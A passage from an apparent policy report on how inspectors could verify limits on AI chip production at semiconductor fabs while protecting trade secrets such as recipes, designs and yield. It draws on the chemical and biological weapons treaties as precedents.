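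The harder parts of the system have worked less well. Any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it. No member has ever requested one. A 1998 US law weakened the system by letting the President refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country. If other states copied these exceptions in a chip agreement, inspectors could lose access to the fab they suspected.

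Syria went further and left part of its weapons programme out of its declarations. After it joined in 2013, the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, but it could never confirm that Syria had declared everything. Inspectors gained much better access only after the government fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) says that teams visited eight undeclared locations in November 2025 and January 2026. A sample taken from one of them on an earlier visit had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. Trade secret rules did not cause this failure, which involved a state weapons programme rather than a commercial plant, but confidentiality rules are of little use if the state lies about which sites inspectors need to visit.

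### The bioweapons protocol that failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began to negotiate a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to randomly chosen laboratories and plants, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had opposed routine visits. The negotiations collapsed. In CBW Magazine (2025), Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue that any future attempt to strengthen the treaty should include declarations and visits like those for chemicals, but they think such an attempt is unlikely soon.

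Drug companies had secrets that were difficult to protect by covering equipment with a sheet. A swab might pick up a few cells of a valuable production strain, which a rival could then grow. A microscope image of a die is just as easy to copy. Companies also had little reason to accept the risk, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous amount of a germ and visits might well miss it. Fab inspectors would have a better case for access if they could state what each disclosure achieved, such as a 95% chance of finding 13 false lots.

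The chemical industry had a commercial reason to cooperate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade in Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, so American chemical companies stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. The drug companies faced no comparable loss. A chip agreement could create a similar incentive by limiting scanner sales, or AI chip purchases, to countries that accept inspections. That might persuade TSMC and its customers, but it would have less effect on SMIC, which already cannot buy the best scanners.

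### Applying the remedies to a fab

Before inspectors enter, staff could cover screens, control panels and any openings that show the inside of a tool, but leave the maker's plate visible. If the reference fab has 1,000 tools and each takes two minutes to cover, the job would take about 33 hours of work, so 17 people could finish it within the two hours' notice that inspectors give. The fab would need covers ready beside every tool. Chemical plants usually have more time to prepare. India's national authority, NACWC, says its escort officers go ahead of the inspectors to help the plant get ready.

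Covering the tools does not hide how many there are or where they stand. An experienced engineer walking through the cleanroom could still estimate the fab's capacity, and might guess from the mix of tools how it makes its transistors. The operator could also hide a wafer carrier under a cover, so inspectors should be able to choose a few tools at random and have staff uncover everything except the screen.

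Software that reports only mismatches between the masks, lots and tool logs would protect recipes well. But inspectors can work out a number from a series of yes-or-no answers. If they could ask whether the yield was above 50%, then above 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and so on, seven answers would place it within one percentage point. The facility agreement should therefore fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

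Inspectors learn something even from the answer to a fixed question. An alarm shows them that a wafer lot is unusual, and the operator may have to reveal a trade secret to explain why. An honest operator with messy records would have to do this more often than one with tidy records.

**Neutral inspectors.** Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can refuse an inspector by name. A chip agreement could also exclude citizens of countries with competing foundries, and bar inspectors from working for a chipmaker or toolmaker for several years after they leave. But most people who can read a wafer map learned to in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan, Europe or China, so a strict citizenship rule would leave the inspectorate with few experts or force it to train its own. The inspectorate would also have to pay people well for the years when they could not work in the industry.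 Inspectors would still remember what they saw, but a process secret loses value as newer processes replace it.

**Analysis on site.** The inspectorate could install its own microscope in a locked room at each fab, so that no die had to leave. Each room might cost $1–2 million, or $20–40 million for 20 fabs. OPCW inspectors likewise analyse most routine industry samples at the plant. Inspectors would image a few small patches of a failed die, examine the images on a computer with no network connection, record whether they matched the declared design, and erase them.

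Software makes mistakes when dust covers part of a die, so a person would sometimes have to look. That person would see the layout of the cells and how closely the fab can pack them, though only in a patch a tenth of a millimetre wide. Keeping everything on site also makes disputes between the operator and the inspectors harder to settle, because a laboratory abroad could not check a result unless the operator released a sealed die.

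**Private comparison of designs.** Hashes cannot match a microscope image to a layout file because the two are never exactly alike. Inspectors would need a computer that could compare them and reveal only whether they match. Chaki, Schallhart and Veith proposed a similar arrangement for software in *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*. It lets a customer check a supplier's program while the supplier keeps the source code secret. They share control of a server. The customer decides what test it runs, and the supplier controls its outside connections so that only the agreed result gets out.

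In a fab, inspectors would supply the program that compares images with layouts, and the operator would guard the output. Both sides would first have to examine the hardware. Harack and colleagues propose a similar but much larger facility for AI agreements, a data centre that rival states would verify together and use to run calculations on secret data. Comparing a few patches of a chip would need only a small machine.

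Newer methods are designed to work without a trusted machine. *BlindMarket* (2026) presents a cryptographic way for a company to test whether a block of chip design meets its requirements before buying it, without seeing the design or relying on a trusted third party. This could help reviewers decide whether a registered design counts as an AI chip, but inspectors would still have to photograph wafers to find out what the fab had printed.

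None of these methods hides that a new design exists. A competitor who saw a register entry for an 800 mm² die from a certain customer would learn that a large processor was on its way, perhaps a year before launch. The register could replace customers' names with codes, but the inspectorate needs to know who the customers are to detect front companies like Sophgo. A small group in the inspectorate could hold the list of names and investigate who owns each customer, while the inspectors who visit fabs would see only the codes.

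### The secret inspectors cannot avoid

Yield is the hardest secret to protect. If an agreement limits the number of working AI chips, inspectors have to know how many the fab makes and how many wafers it used. Anyone who knows both numbers can calculate the yield, given 64 candidate dies per wafer. Destroying the rejects under supervision does not hide the yield, because inspectors can also calculate it from the rejects' weight.

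The inspectorate could protect a fab's yield by splitting the counts between two teams. One team would count wafers and the other good dies, and each would enter its total into a sealed computer that reported only whether the die balance came to zero. The yield would stay secret only if the teams never shared their totals. Governments would also have to do without published totals. SMIC makes most of China's advanced chips, so a figure for China's output of AI dies, together with the number of AI wafers, would come close to revealing SMIC's yield.

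Publishing yield figures after a delay would do less harm. If yield losses fell by 4% a month, the slower rate in Leachman's survey, the reference fab's yield would rise from 49% to about 69% in a year. A rival who saw the year-old figure would badly underestimate the fab's current yield, though inspectors would still need the current figure.

Inspectors can avoid asking about yield only if the agreement caps something other than working chips, such as the number of AI wafers or candidate dies. They would then no longer have to test rejects or watch their destruction, and the operator would gain nothing by falsifying test results. But as its yield rose from 49% to 69%, the fab could make 40% more working chips under the same cap.

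SMIC would probably prefer a cap on wafers, because Washington could use a verified yield to judge how well its export controls were working. Under a wafer cap, the other members would have to accept much less certainty about the number of chips. Published estimates of SMIC's yield range from 5% to just over 50%. If its dies were the size of the reference fab's, a cap of 5,000 AI wafers a month could allow anywhere from 16,000 to more than 160,000 working dies a month.
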